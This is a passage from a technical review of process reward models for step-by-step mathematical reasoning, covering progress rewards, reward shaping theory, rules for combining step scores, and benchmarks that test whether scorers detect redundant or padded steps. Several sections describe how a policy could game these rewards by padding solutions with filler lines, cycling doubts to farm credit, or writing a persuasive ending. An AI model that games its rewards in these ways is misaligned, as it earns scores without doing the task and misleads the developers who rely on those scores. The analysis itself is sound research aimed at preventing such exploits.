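A neutral step scores zero in every column, but a very useful step also scores zero in the bottom right cell, so a zero from a strong prover is weak evidence that a step was neutral. The best K depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. In beam search with a small Gemma 2 model from Google, Setlur and colleagues got better results with K = 4 than with 2 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the largest they tried, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion one.

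Beam search that combined progress with value needed about an eighth of the computation of beam search on value alone. Reinforcement learning with progress rewards reached more than 7% higher accuracy than training with a learned outcome scorer. These gains support measuring progress in general, but they do not show how much withholding credit for neutral steps contributed, because the prover's advantages changed the reward for every kind of step.

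*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the estimated chance of success after a step by the chance at the start of the problem, and labels the step correct if this contribution ratio is above 0.5. It estimates both chances from rollouts, weighted by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. The next table shows what an empty line would get under each rule in four positions, assuming exact values and, for the hard label, eight rollouts.

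| Position of the empty line | Chance at the start | Chance before and after the line | Soft label | Probability that the hard label is 1 | Advantage | Contribution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of an easy problem | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Opening of a hard problem | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After a breakthrough on a hard problem | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 12.0 |
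| After a mistake on an easy problem | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.11 |

The ratio corrects for difficulty, so an opening restatement passes even on a hard problem. But it compares the current chance with the chance at the start, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the latest step. If earlier steps have raised the chance from 0.2 to 0.9 and an error then cuts it to 0.15, the ratio is 0.75 and the error passes. If several slightly awkward lines have lowered the chance from 0.8 to 0.41, the next line fails at an estimate of 0.40 or less, even if it only restates something.

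Sun and colleagues set the threshold after comparing ratios with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, where some steps that people had marked as incorrect still had positive ratios. The scorer trained on their 50,000 labelled steps was good for its cost. When used to choose among 128 solutions from a small Gemma model, it reached 38.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 35.8% for a scorer trained on PRM800K.

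### Why padding earns nothing when progress is summed

Write V₀ for the value before the first step and V₁, V₂ and so on for the value after each step. If every step earns its advantage, a solution with T steps earns

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀.

Each value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the sum is the final value minus the starting value. The final value, V_T, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. From a starting value of 0.4, a correct solution scores 0.6 and a wrong one −0.4, however many steps it takes. A detour that lowers the value by 0.2 and then restores it does not change the total.

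Designers of learning systems often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, but people knew long before language models that these rewards can change which behaviour is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a well-known case from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

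In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved which extra rewards can be added without changing the set of optimal policies. Let Φ, the potential, assign a number to every state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding a reward of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) for each move leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse, that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment cannot safely add any other kind of reward for moves, except one that rescales the original. For a model that reasons in steps, the state is the text so far, and the natural potential is the value of that state.

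The guarantee has conditions. Without discounting, every policy must be certain to reach an end state, after which there are no further rewards. The potential at the end also matters, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows by writing out the sum for a run of N moves:

total with extra rewards = original total + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The first state is the same for every policy, so its term doesn't affect which policy scores best, but the last state depends on the policy, so its term can. In Grześ's counterexample, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Unless the discount is very steep, the second ending scores higher, so the learner is drawn to it. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit, fixes this.

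If a PRM estimates the values and rates the last line of a wrong solution at 0.9, the summed progress is 0.9 − V₀. Padding in the middle still adds nothing to this sum, however inaccurate the PRM is there, because its errors cancel along with the true values. But a persuasive ending raises the sum even when the solution is wrong, so the designer has to replace the PRM's last estimate with the checked result, or set it to zero and reward the result separately.

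Discounting also makes a small difference. A step that leaves the potential at Φ receives a reward of γΦ − Φ, which is −(1 − γ)Φ. With Φ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, each such step receives −0.008. If the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to a goal, each such step receives a small positive reward, but these gains cancel out at the end of the run.

The theorem is about which policy is best, and training may take a long time to find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task with lava. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns an extra reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because ending the run resets a negative potential to zero. A learner that responds mainly to the next reward will be misled, even though the discounted extra rewards add up to the same total in both runs, so that their overall returns differ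 only in the task reward.

Setlur and colleagues' method falls outside the guarantee for a related reason. It credits each step only with its own progress, which lets the prover change what the policy learns. If each step also got credit for all the progress that followed it, the prover's advantages would sum to the final result minus a number fixed before the step, and on average the update would point in the same direction as training on the outcome alone. A neutral step still gets zero from the prover, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

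Small changes to the reward can bring back the bicycle's problem. If a designer sets all negative advantages to zero to avoid discouraging exploration, a policy can write a doubt that lowers the value by 0.2, earn 0.2 by withdrawing it, and repeat. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* prevents this by crediting a step only for the amount by which it raises the value above its previous high, so the total credit cannot exceed 1 − V₀. The problem can also arise when a model predicts advantages directly instead of subtracting two values. If it overrates empty lines by 0.01 on average, a hundred of them earn as much as a correct answer.

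### Adding, averaging, multiplying or taking the lowest score

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a solution has five useful steps that score 0.95 each, and a padded version adds ten filler lines. A PRM that treats neutral steps as right might give each filler line 0.99, since little in it could be wrong, while one that treats them as wrong might give each 0.2.

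| Rule | Five useful steps | With ten filler lines at 0.99 | With ten filler lines at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 14.65 | 6.75 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.977 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.774 | 0.700 | 0.00000008 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

The sum rewards padding in both cases. Even a filler step that the PRM scores as probably wrong, at 0.2, raises the total. Counting neutral steps as wrong therefore doesn't stop padding under a sum unless bad steps score below zero.

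Under the mean, filler raises the sound solution's score only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.977, but it can also offset the low score of a false step. A second solution with four steps at 0.95 and one false step at 0.3 has a mean of 0.82. Adding seventeen filler lines at 0.99 raises that mean above 0.95, so best-of-N would choose it over the sound, unpadded solution.

Multiplying the scores estimates the chance that every step is right, assuming the scores are independent probabilities. Each line scored 0.99 lowers the product by about 1%. That is negligible for a short solution, but 115 filler lines bring the sound solution's product below the faulty solution's 0.244. Reasoning traces that run for pages can easily contain that many restatements and checks. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since repeating an established fact adds hardly any risk of error.

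Under the minimum, filler scored at 0.99 has no effect. But a single line of filler scored at 0.2 sets the score for the whole solution, which then ranks below the faulty one at 0.3. More padding at the same score doesn't lower it further. The minimum is therefore the most robust of the four rules if neutral steps count as right, but a poor choice if they count as wrong. On PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product and the minimum.

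Developers use several of these rules. Wang and colleagues rank solutions by the minimum, and Sun and colleagues by either the minimum or the score of the last step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* mentions a form of credit based on the minimum as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its rewards. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares several PRMs, most of which rank solutions by the mean, one by the minimum and one by the sum. The same padding would therefore help a solution under one scorer and not affect it under another.

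The right way to combine step scores depends on what they measure. Some researchers use "PRM" for a model that estimates whether a step is correct, and others for one that estimates value, the chance of reaching a right answer from that step. If five steps each have a value of 0.95, the chance of a right answer after the fifth is 0.95. Multiplying the values gives 0.774, which has no clear meaning as a probability. If the values are exact, the last one is enough to score the solution, and filler steps don't change it.

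Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) build the idea of the minimum into training in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Their PRM learns only from whether final answers are right, and estimates the probability that each partial solution contains an error. When they used the largest of these probabilities as the solution's score, the PRM gave meaningful scores only at the last step, because the last partial solution contains all the others. They switched to a weighted average that favours high error probabilities, with a temperature that controls how strongly.

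Adding steps with low error probabilities barely changes this weighted average. Suppose four steps have error probabilities of 0.05 and one has 0.7. The plain mean is 0.18, and adding ten empty lines at 0.01 each lowers it to 0.067. At a temperature of 0.1, the weighted average only falls from 0.696 to 0.689. However, every partial solution that contains a mistake counts as wrong, so a harmless restatement after the mistake should also get a high error probability.

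### Where progress misjudges an exploratory step

A zero advantage suits a line that only repeats something, but it is less clear what score a failed attempt should get. Setlur and colleagues themselves note that a model may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer.

Suppose a problem can be solved by factoring but not by substitution, and a policy has a 0.36 chance of solving it. The policy writes that it will try substitution, and its chance falls to 0.22 because it often gets stuck there. It then shows that substitution cannot work, and its chance rises to 0.90. The two advantages are −0.14 and +0.68. The detour earns +0.54 overall, but step-by-step scoring penalizes the attempt and gives all the reward to its rejection. The penalty relies on hindsight, because whoever computed the values knew the answer, while the policy may have had no way to determine which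 method would work. On another problem, the same opening might have raised its chance.

The result also depends on which model continues the solution. Suppose a weaker model rules out substitution but has no clear alternative, so its chance of solving the problem drops from 0.36 to 0.20. A stronger model usually finds the right method next, so its chance rises from 0.60 to 0.95. The same failed attempt has an advantage of −0.16 for the weaker model and +0.35 for the stronger one. For an even stronger model that solves the problem 99% of the time from either point, the attempt would be neutral.

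Setlur and colleagues' analysis gives a reason for caution about training on the stronger model's rating. They derive a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one update. The bound rises with the spread of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might write, and falls when prover and policy rank those steps in opposite orders. In this example, the stronger model is the prover, and its advantage for the step has the opposite sign from the weaker policy's. Training on the stronger model's rating would teach the weaker policy to write a dead end that it cannot yet use.

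Because of the same dependence, a false step can get a good label when the completer tends to repair it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels from seven completers with human labels on part of PRM800K. The completers' labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger completers did not always produce better labels, since those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the human labels more often than those from a general model with 32 billion.

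To correct for repairs, the researchers had a language model read each successful rollout and decide whether a later step explicitly revises or negates the step being scored. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With the larger of two judges, this check raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. It is likely to penalize exploratory steps, though. If a good solution guesses "perhaps one of the numbers is 9" and later rejects the guess, the judge may treat the rejection as a repair and count the success against the guess, even though the guess was never stated as fact. The check could therefore change the scores of both the guess and an outright false claim from good to bad without distinguishing between them.

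Sampling noise is also a problem, especially for neutral steps. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 both before and after an empty line, and a developer estimates each with eight rollouts. The measured advantage will typically be too high or too low by about 0.25, which is as large as the effect of a very useful step. Reducing the typical error to 0.02 would take about 1,250 rollouts at each point. If the developer also sets negative measurements to zero, only the upward errors remain, and an empty line earns about 0.1 on average. Ten empty lines would then earn roughly as much as a correct answer, even if the model that scores them has no flaws.

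On very hard problems, the estimates can also miss real progress. If a step doubles the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02, eight rollouts before it and eight after it will all fail about 79% of the time. The measured advantage is then zero, the same as for a restatement. To handle this, Sun and colleagues start with 16 rollouts from the beginning of each problem and add more until over ten have succeeded. At a success rate of 0.01 that takes about 1,100 rollouts, so the problems where it would be most useful to distinguish a breakthrough from a step that changes nothing also need the most rollouts to label.

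## Whether scoring models can recognise a valid step that does not help

The filler-line scores of 0.99 and 0.2 in the padding examples above were made up for illustration. Researchers have since measured how real PRMs score such lines. They ran PRMs on finished solutions, many of which they had padded on purpose, and in most of these tests they did not train a model on the scores.

### Counting neutral steps as right or wrong when ranking

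Lightman and colleagues directly compared the two ways of counting a neutral step. Their PRM gives each step separate probabilities of being positive, neutral and negative. To score a step, they either added the neutral probability to the positive one or left it out. They then took the product or minimum of the step scores and used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems.

| | Product | Minimum |
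|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% (391 problems) | 77.6% (388 problems) |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% (387 problems) | 77.8% (389 problems) |

The largest gap, 0.8 points, is four problems. Even if the two rules disagreed on only those four problems, all four would favour the same rule by chance one time in eight. Which rule does better also depends on how step scores are combined. Counting neutral steps as positive solves four more problems when the scores are multiplied, but one fewer when the minimum is used. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor and count neutral steps as positive in the rest of their work.

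The near-tie probably arose because all 1,860 candidates came from the same model and shared its habits, even though a single filler line at 0.2 can give a good solution a low score under the minimum. Suppose every solution opens by restating the problem, and the PRM gives that line a 0.3 chance of being positive. Counting neutral steps as negative then cuts every product to about a third, and the ranking stays the same. But a policy trained on that score could more than triple its reward by dropping the restatement. Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the PRM's scores, so their comparison could not detect this incentive.

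All four figures also come from one trained PRM, with its output interpreted in different ways. Merging the labels before training would produce a different PRM, which the table does not include.

### A separate score for redundancy

The same three probabilities can score correctness and usefulness separately. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, did this with ReasonEval, a set of scorers that they trained on PRM800K, starting from seven open models. Each step gets two scores:

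validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

A solution's validity is the lowest validity of any of its steps, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy of any step. A line that plainly restates the problem should score close to 1 on both, so nobody has to decide whether it was right or wrong. The redundancy score is hard to interpret on its own because a step that is 80% likely to be positive and 20% likely to be neutral gets 0.2, the same as a step that is 80% likely to be negative and 20% likely to be neutral.

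Xia and colleagues tested how well scorers find faulty steps when validity leaves out the neutral probability. They used AUC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random faulty step below a random sound one, where 50% is guessing. Leaving out the neutral probability lowered AUC for all seven scorers, by 3.2 to 12.9 points. Whether to include it matters far more here than in Lightman and colleagues' ranking test. A low positive probability can mean that a step is false or only that it adds nothing, and a scorer that confuses the two raises false alarms.

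The main test compared how well scorers detect errors and redundancy. For errors, undergraduates labelled 159 solutions from two families of open models. All of the solutions reached the right answer, but 83 contained a wrong step. For redundancy, Xia and colleagues took 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of which had redundant steps. The table gives AUC in percent for two ReasonEval scorers and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

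| Scorer | Faulty solutions | Faulty steps | Redundant solutions | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, from Llemma-34B | 90.8 | 92.8 | 62.7 | 67.3 |
| ReasonEval, from WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 72.2 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 77.3 | 77.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 |

Redundancy was much harder to detect than errors, and the best step-level result was 72.2%. The redundancy test should have been easier for ReasonEval, because its solutions and labels came from the dataset ReasonEval was trained on, while the error test used solutions in an unfamiliar style. The Math-Shepherd PRM did little better than guessing on redundancy, which is unsurprising because its training data had only two labels.

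Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the "inherent ambiguity" of redundancy. OpenAI's labelling instructions support this explanation because they let each labeller decide when a list of powers of 2 stops being useful, so even an ideal scorer would disagree with some of the labels. OpenAI did not publish how often labellers agreed on neutral steps, so it is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

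Xia and colleagues also found that scorers built on models that were better at mathematics detected more errors but not more redundancy. As another possible cause, they suggest that the developers of those models had worked on correctness and paid less attention to efficiency.

They called a step redundant if its neutral probability exceeded a cut-off of 0.15. About 12% of PRM800K's labels are neutral, so a scorer that had learned only this average would give every step 0.12. A useful cut-off so close to the average suggests that the scorers rarely gave a step a high neutral probability.

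Xia and colleagues scored 100 sampled solutions to each problem in MATH, a standard set of competition-level problems, and found that solutions with wrong answers scored as more redundant. They interpret this as a sign that a model makes more attempts that make no progress when it is unsure how to solve a problem. If so, the redundancy score partly measures how unsure the model was, and a penalty on redundancy would fall most heavily on problems where the model had to search for an approach.

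Even a weak redundancy score can help when filtering thousands of solutions. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 solutions written by GPT-3.5, removed those with a redundancy above 0.15, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the rest. It solved 21.8% of MATH problems, compared with 20.3% after training on a random selection of the same size, and its solutions were about 9% shorter. Training on the full set gave 22.2%, so filtering reduced the amount of training data and the length of the solutions but did not raise accuracy above that of the full set.

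### Redundant steps added to correct solutions

Ambiguity should matter less when someone has inserted the redundant steps deliberately. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o add flaws to fully correct solutions from PRM800K. Of its 6,216 cases, 758 test for redundancy and 758 for circular logic. In a redundancy case, a solution that went straight from A to B passes through an unnecessary C. In a circular case, the solution leaves A, takes further steps and returns to A before going on. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark and accepted more than 92% of the edits.

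The main score averages how well a scorer recognises sound steps and how well it recognises flawed ones. Human volunteers scored 80.2 on redundancy and 81.7 on circular logic, on 50 cases each. The fourteen open PRMs averaged 50.5 on redundancy. Only about two of the fifteen steps in a typical redundancy case are flawed, so a scorer that passed every step would get about 46.5, only four points below the PRM average.

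The separate rates for the two kinds of step are easier to interpret than the combined score:

| Model | Redundant steps flagged | Other steps passed | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 97.4% | 50.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 94.0% | 61.0 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 43.7% | 55.6% | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 66.5% | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 47.1% | 90.9% | 68.5 |

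The Math-Shepherd PRM flags many redundant steps only because it flags nearly half of all steps. GPT-4o, a general model that Song and colleagues prompted to act as a critic, also flags too much, though less severely, and rejects a third of the sound steps. Gemini has the best balance between catching redundant steps and accepting sound ones. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and current general models may do better.

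The large Qwen PRM is the clearest case of a scorer that finds errors but ignores redundancy. It flagged 50.6% of steps that contradicted an established fact, but only 5.4% of redundant ones. Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants. PRMBench marks redundant steps as errors, which in effect turns each neutral label into a negative one, whereas a PRM meant only to find errors is right to pass a true statement that adds nothing. Ambiguity alone cannot explain the misses, though, because people found most of the redundant steps that the PRMs passed.

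ReasonEval's result needs some caution because the model was trained on PRM800K, and its training data may have included the original versions of these solutions. It could then have picked out an inserted line because the line was new, rather than because it did not help. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its own PRMBench comparison.

#### A detour that the benchmark marks as an error

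The circular cases are harder because a model that tries an approach, finds that it fails and returns to where it was has also left A and come back to A. A scorer that learned to reject every solution with this pattern would reject backtracking along with pointless loops.

Song and colleagues include an example in their category for factual errors that comes close to a valid step that does not help. The solution to a trigonometry problem reaches a product of sines, followed by several lines on the formula for a sum of sines. Those lines end with "But this step doesn't help us compute the original product of sines." The solution then returns to the product and gives the correct answer, 1/8.

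The benchmark labels all eight of these steps wrong. Only the evaluation of the sum is false, because it uses 1 for the sine of 45 degrees. The formula is correct, and so is the remark that it doesn't help. Someone could fairly fault the final line for giving no derivation, but not for its value. GPT-4o gave the remark a score of −50, and Song and colleagues describe GPT-4o's scores on this example as relatively accurate. ReasonEval-7B gave the remark 72.5, which counts as a failure. One example is little evidence of how common such labels are, but here a scorer does better by marking down an honest statement that an attempt has failed.

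Song and colleagues suggest that developers could make PRMs stricter about redundancy by training them on fewer neutral examples, but they did not test this. The effect would probably depend on how those examples were labelled. If neutral steps were labelled as correct, removing them would mean fewer examples that teach the model to accept redundant text. If they had their own label, as in ReasonEval, the model would have fewer examples from which to learn to recognise redundancy.

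#### Little connection to ranking

PRMBench also helps to explain the near-tie in Lightman and colleagues' table, because its results show that a scorer can be poor at judging single steps and still pick good solutions. Song and colleagues had thirteen PRMs each choose among eight solutions per problem, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge. The PRMs' average accuracies were between 82.6% and 84.4%, although their overall PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 68.2. Qwen's large PRM, which flagged one redundant step in twenty, reached 84.2%, and ReasonEval-7B, which flagged one in four, reached 82.9%.

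### Longer steps score higher

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that padding a step raises its PRM score. They lengthened existing steps without changing the meaning, either by duplicating the text or by having a language model rewrite it more wordily, and the same PRM consistently scored the longer versions higher. A PRM that merely ignored redundancy would have given both versions the same score.

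This affects the choice of a rule for combining scores. An extra line scored 0.99 does not change the minimum, but padding the weakest line raises even the minimum if the PRM gives longer lines higher scores. Zheng and colleagues used the minimum in their own tests, and their uncorrected PRM favoured long solutions.

Their correction uses a second, smaller component to estimate how much of the score is due to length. It subtracts that amount from the score, along with a plain penalty for each token (a word fragment that language models read and write). They tested it by choosing among 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each of 500 competition problems. The average length of the chosen solution fell from 556 to 313 tokens, and accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%. A lighter version of the correction, applied to a Qwen2.5-Math PRM, cut the average length from 595 to 331 tokens and raised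 accuracy from 45.0% to 49.0%. The plain penalty without the second component shortened the chosen solutions by about a tenth and did not improve accuracy on these problems, perhaps because it lowers the score for a long calculation as much as for a long restatement.

PRMs may accept redundant steps partly because they are lenient towards all steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs of several designs give high scores to plausible but false steps, and traces this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones. Even a solution that goes wrong usually has several correct steps before its first mistake. General leniency fits the results for ReasonEval-7B, which flagged only 21.2% of the flawed steps across PRMBench. It fits the results for the large Qwen PRM less well, since that model was far more lenient towards redundant steps than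 towards errors.

### Five kinds of inefficiency in simple word problems

Lee and Yu ran the most detailed test of this question in *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026). They took 7,473 human-written solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and made one randomly chosen step in each less efficient. A simple rule produced the exact duplicates, and GPT-4o wrote the rest under instructions to keep the text true without advancing the solution. The examples below all come from one line, which multiplies 10 adults by a ticket price of $8 to get $80.

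| Kind of inefficiency | What the padded solution contains |
|---|---|
| Duplication | The same line again |
| Paraphrase | "10 multiplied by 8 equals $80" |
| Decomposition | Four lines that identify the 10, identify the 8, multiply them and state the result |
| Circular reasoning | Dividing 80 by 10 to get 8, then multiplying back to 80 |
| Irrelevance | A remark that the adults spent their money on tickets and not on snacks |

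Lee and Yu checked 30 of GPT-4o's examples of each kind. All 30 circular examples met the requirements, as did 29 of the irrelevant ones and 26 of the decompositions. The decompositions that failed were mainly of calculations too simple to break up.

They then measured what share of the added steps each scorer kept. A lower share means the scorer recognised more of the padding. The last column gives the range across the five sets for the original human-written steps.

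| Scorer | Duplication | Paraphrase | Decomposition | Circular | Irrelevance | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 84% | 89% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% | 97% | 94–96% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 86% | 89% | 82% | 91% | 85% | 87–93% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 78% | 73% | 76% | 38% | 3% | 91–96% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 66% | 73% | 79% | 48% | 15% | 96–99% |
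| CAID | 0% | 2% | 20% | 2% | 16% | 48–58% |

The smaller Qwen PRM kept exact duplicates slightly more often than the original steps around them, so it did not identify duplicates as unhelpful. The larger one rejected 16% of duplicates and 5% of original steps, a small difference given that simple text matching can find exact duplicates.

Using its redundancy score, the 34-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval rejected nearly all of the irrelevant remarks but, oddly, kept most of the exact copies. Models rarely repeat a line word for word in solutions like those in PRM800K, so the scorer may have had few such copies to learn from. Lee and Yu do not report the cut-offs they used for the other scorers, and a stricter redundancy cut-off would have lowered ReasonEval's figures.

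The decomposition column needs to be read differently from the others because its padding replaces the original step instead of sitting beside it, as it does in the other four sets. Deleting every added line would therefore also delete the calculation. These solutions have about five added lines each, so a scorer that kept only the one with the calculation would keep about 19% of the added lines.

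It is also debatable whether splitting a calculation into smaller steps is wasteful. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, compare two solutions to the same addition problem, one with 13 short steps and 242 tokens and the other with 6 longer steps and 348 tokens. The first is less efficient by number of steps but more efficient by amount of text. OpenAI's labelling instructions favoured short steps.

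#### How Lee and Yu's own metric works

CAID, the last row in the table, needs no training on labels. It uses two small models with 146 million parameters in total. One turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a program can measure how similar two texts are, with 1 as the maximum. The other measures perplexity, or how unexpected a text is.

| Signal | How CAID calculates it | Cut-off | Action |
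|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Similarity between the step and the one before it | above 0.85 | Delete |
| Relevance | Similarity between the step and the question | below 0.25 | Delete |
| Density | Logarithm of the step's perplexity, divided by its length | below 0.1 | Merge |
| Progress | 1 minus the similarity between the text so far with and without the step | below 0.03 × 0.95ᵗ at step t | Merge |

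An exact copy placed right after the original has a similarity of 1 with it, so the perfect result on duplicates follows from the definition. The density signal is mostly a limit on length. Perplexity is already an average over tokens, so dividing its logarithm by length penalises long steps even if every word is informative. With a perplexity of 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, a step passes if it has up to 30 tokens and fails if it is longer.

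None of the four signals depends on whether the step is true. CAID could therefore replace a redundancy score but not a PRM.

CAID's main weakness is that it flagged about half of the original human-written steps. Lee and Yu argue that this reveals waste in the human solutions, and point out that CAID marked 98.5% of the flagged steps for merging and only 1.5% for deletion. One of their examples is the line "Each child's ticket is $4", which follows a line that divides 44 by 11 to get 4. It repeats the number but also identifies it as the price of a ticket, and a pupil who left it out might lose a mark.

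The human solutions may well contain waste, but a metric that was too strict could also flag half of all ordinary steps. Lee and Yu needed a test that did not rely on their own metric to find out whether it was too strict.

### Deleting or rewriting the flagged steps

They tested CAID's marks by compressing solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and CAID marked their steps. A procedure called PACE then deleted some of the marked steps and had a language model rewrite others into fewer, denser ones. PACE stops merging if the next step is too different from the text it would join, or if that text is already dense. Llama then received the compressed solution without its final answer and had to work it out again. If the flagged steps had been necessary, accuracy should have fallen.

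Accuracy changed by less than one point on each of the three datasets. On GSM8K, solutions shrank by 31% and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, or about twelve of the roughly 1,300 test problems. On a set of common-sense questions, solutions shrank by 53% and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On a set of science questions, solutions shrank by 44% and accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

Lee and Yu also tried simpler ways of cutting the GSM8K solutions:

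| Treatment | Steps removed | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 82.03% |
| Delete near-repeats | 15.5% | 7.4% | 84.46% |
| Also delete irrelevant and low-density steps | 21.7% | 20.1% | 84.53% |
| Also delete low-progress steps | 72.5% | 11.2% | 76.65% |
| Merge without the two safeguards | 70.4% | 45.1% | 76.95% |
| Full method | 53.5% | 31.1% | 81.12% |
| Delete 30% of steps at random | 30.0% | 21.4% | 76.88% |
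| Delete half of the steps at random | 50.0% | 32.9% | 66.72% |

Deleting near-repeats did no harm and may have helped. Part of the gain in accuracy could come from giving Llama a second try at the answer, because the 82.03% baseline is for its original answers and the table has no row for a second try with the full solution. Deleting low-progress steps as well lowered accuracy to 5.4 points below the original. Lee and Yu conclude that such steps act as connecting material that a model can condense but not omit.

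That treatment removed nearly three quarters of all steps and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, while removing half at random lowered it by 15.3. Low-progress steps therefore mattered much less than ordinary ones, but they still had some value. The treatment's row is hard to reconcile with the one above it, because it shows far more steps removed but fewer tokens saved. Accuracy clearly fell, but a precise estimate of the loss per deleted step would be unreliable.

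A PRM that passes nearly every valid step leaves a compressor almost nothing to cut. When Lee and Yu replaced CAID with PRMs, PACE saved only 5.9% of tokens and reached 83.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and saved 7.2% and reached 79.8% with ThinkPRM-14B.

All of this cutting took place after Llama had finished, so PACE measures what a model needs to read an answer off a solution it has already written. The policy might not have found the solution if it had written only the compressed version, just as an author may need rough work to find a proof that readers can follow without it.

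### Padded solutions and real searches

None of the five kinds of inefficiency in Lee and Yu's benchmark is a sensible attempt that failed. GPT-4o wrote most of the padding after being given a complete solution and told to add lines that made no progress, so those lines were useless by design. When a model tries a substitution on an unfamiliar problem, it cannot predict whether the substitution will help. A scorer could therefore reject every padded line in the benchmark and still be unable to tell a promising attempt from an aimless one.

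The artificial checks differ from real ones in a similar way. Dividing 80 by 10 and multiplying back cannot fail, because the original multiplication was right. Long and colleagues found that when reasoning models recheck their own results, about 5–15% of the checks do not confirm them. A scorer that learned from padded solutions to treat checking as waste would also penalise the checks that catch mistakes.

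GSM8K is also too easy to require much search. In Song and colleagues' ranking test, taking the most common of eight answers from an open reasoning model released in 2024 was right on 95.4% of GSM8K problems, and the thirteen PRMs scored between 95.8% and 97.1%. On problems this easy, a model can usually produce the next step directly, so text that does not advance the solution is probably unnecessary. On a hard problem, similar text may help the model work out which method to use.

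The solutions are also short, with Lee and Yu's originals averaging about 4.6 steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports averages of 22 to 70 steps for four reasoning models on competition problems, and Pan and colleagues count 253 for a 7-billion-parameter model on a harder competition. In a trace of that length, a repeated result may come a hundred lines after the original, so CAID's comparison with the previous step would miss it. As the text grows, each new line also changes its overall meaning less. CAID lowers its progress cut-off to allow for this, but Lee and Yu tested it only on fairly short solutions.

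Researchers have begun to study reasoning without artificial padding. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* deletes one step at a time from a natural trace and calls the step critical if the answer changes. But if a trace derives the same result twice, deleting either derivation doesn't change the answer, so the test counts both as dispensable even though the answer needs one of them.

People can recognise a valid step that does not help. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), annotators read reasoning from six models on 100 programming tasks each and marked every step as essential or non-essential. They found efficiency problems in 33.5% of the 600 traces. Non-essential steps included both those that repeat earlier content and those that "do not advance the solution", so a scorer trained on these labels could still learn to treat a failed attempt the same as a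 repeated line.

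## What plans, doubts and failed attempts contribute to an answer

An annotator who marks a line as non-essential is judging a finished text. To find out whether the model needed the line, a researcher has to change the reasoning and let the model continue. Lee and Yu did part of this by deleting low-progress steps from solutions Llama had already finished, which lowered accuracy. Other researchers have intervened earlier, in the middle of a solution or before training began, but none of them rewarded or penalised individual steps.

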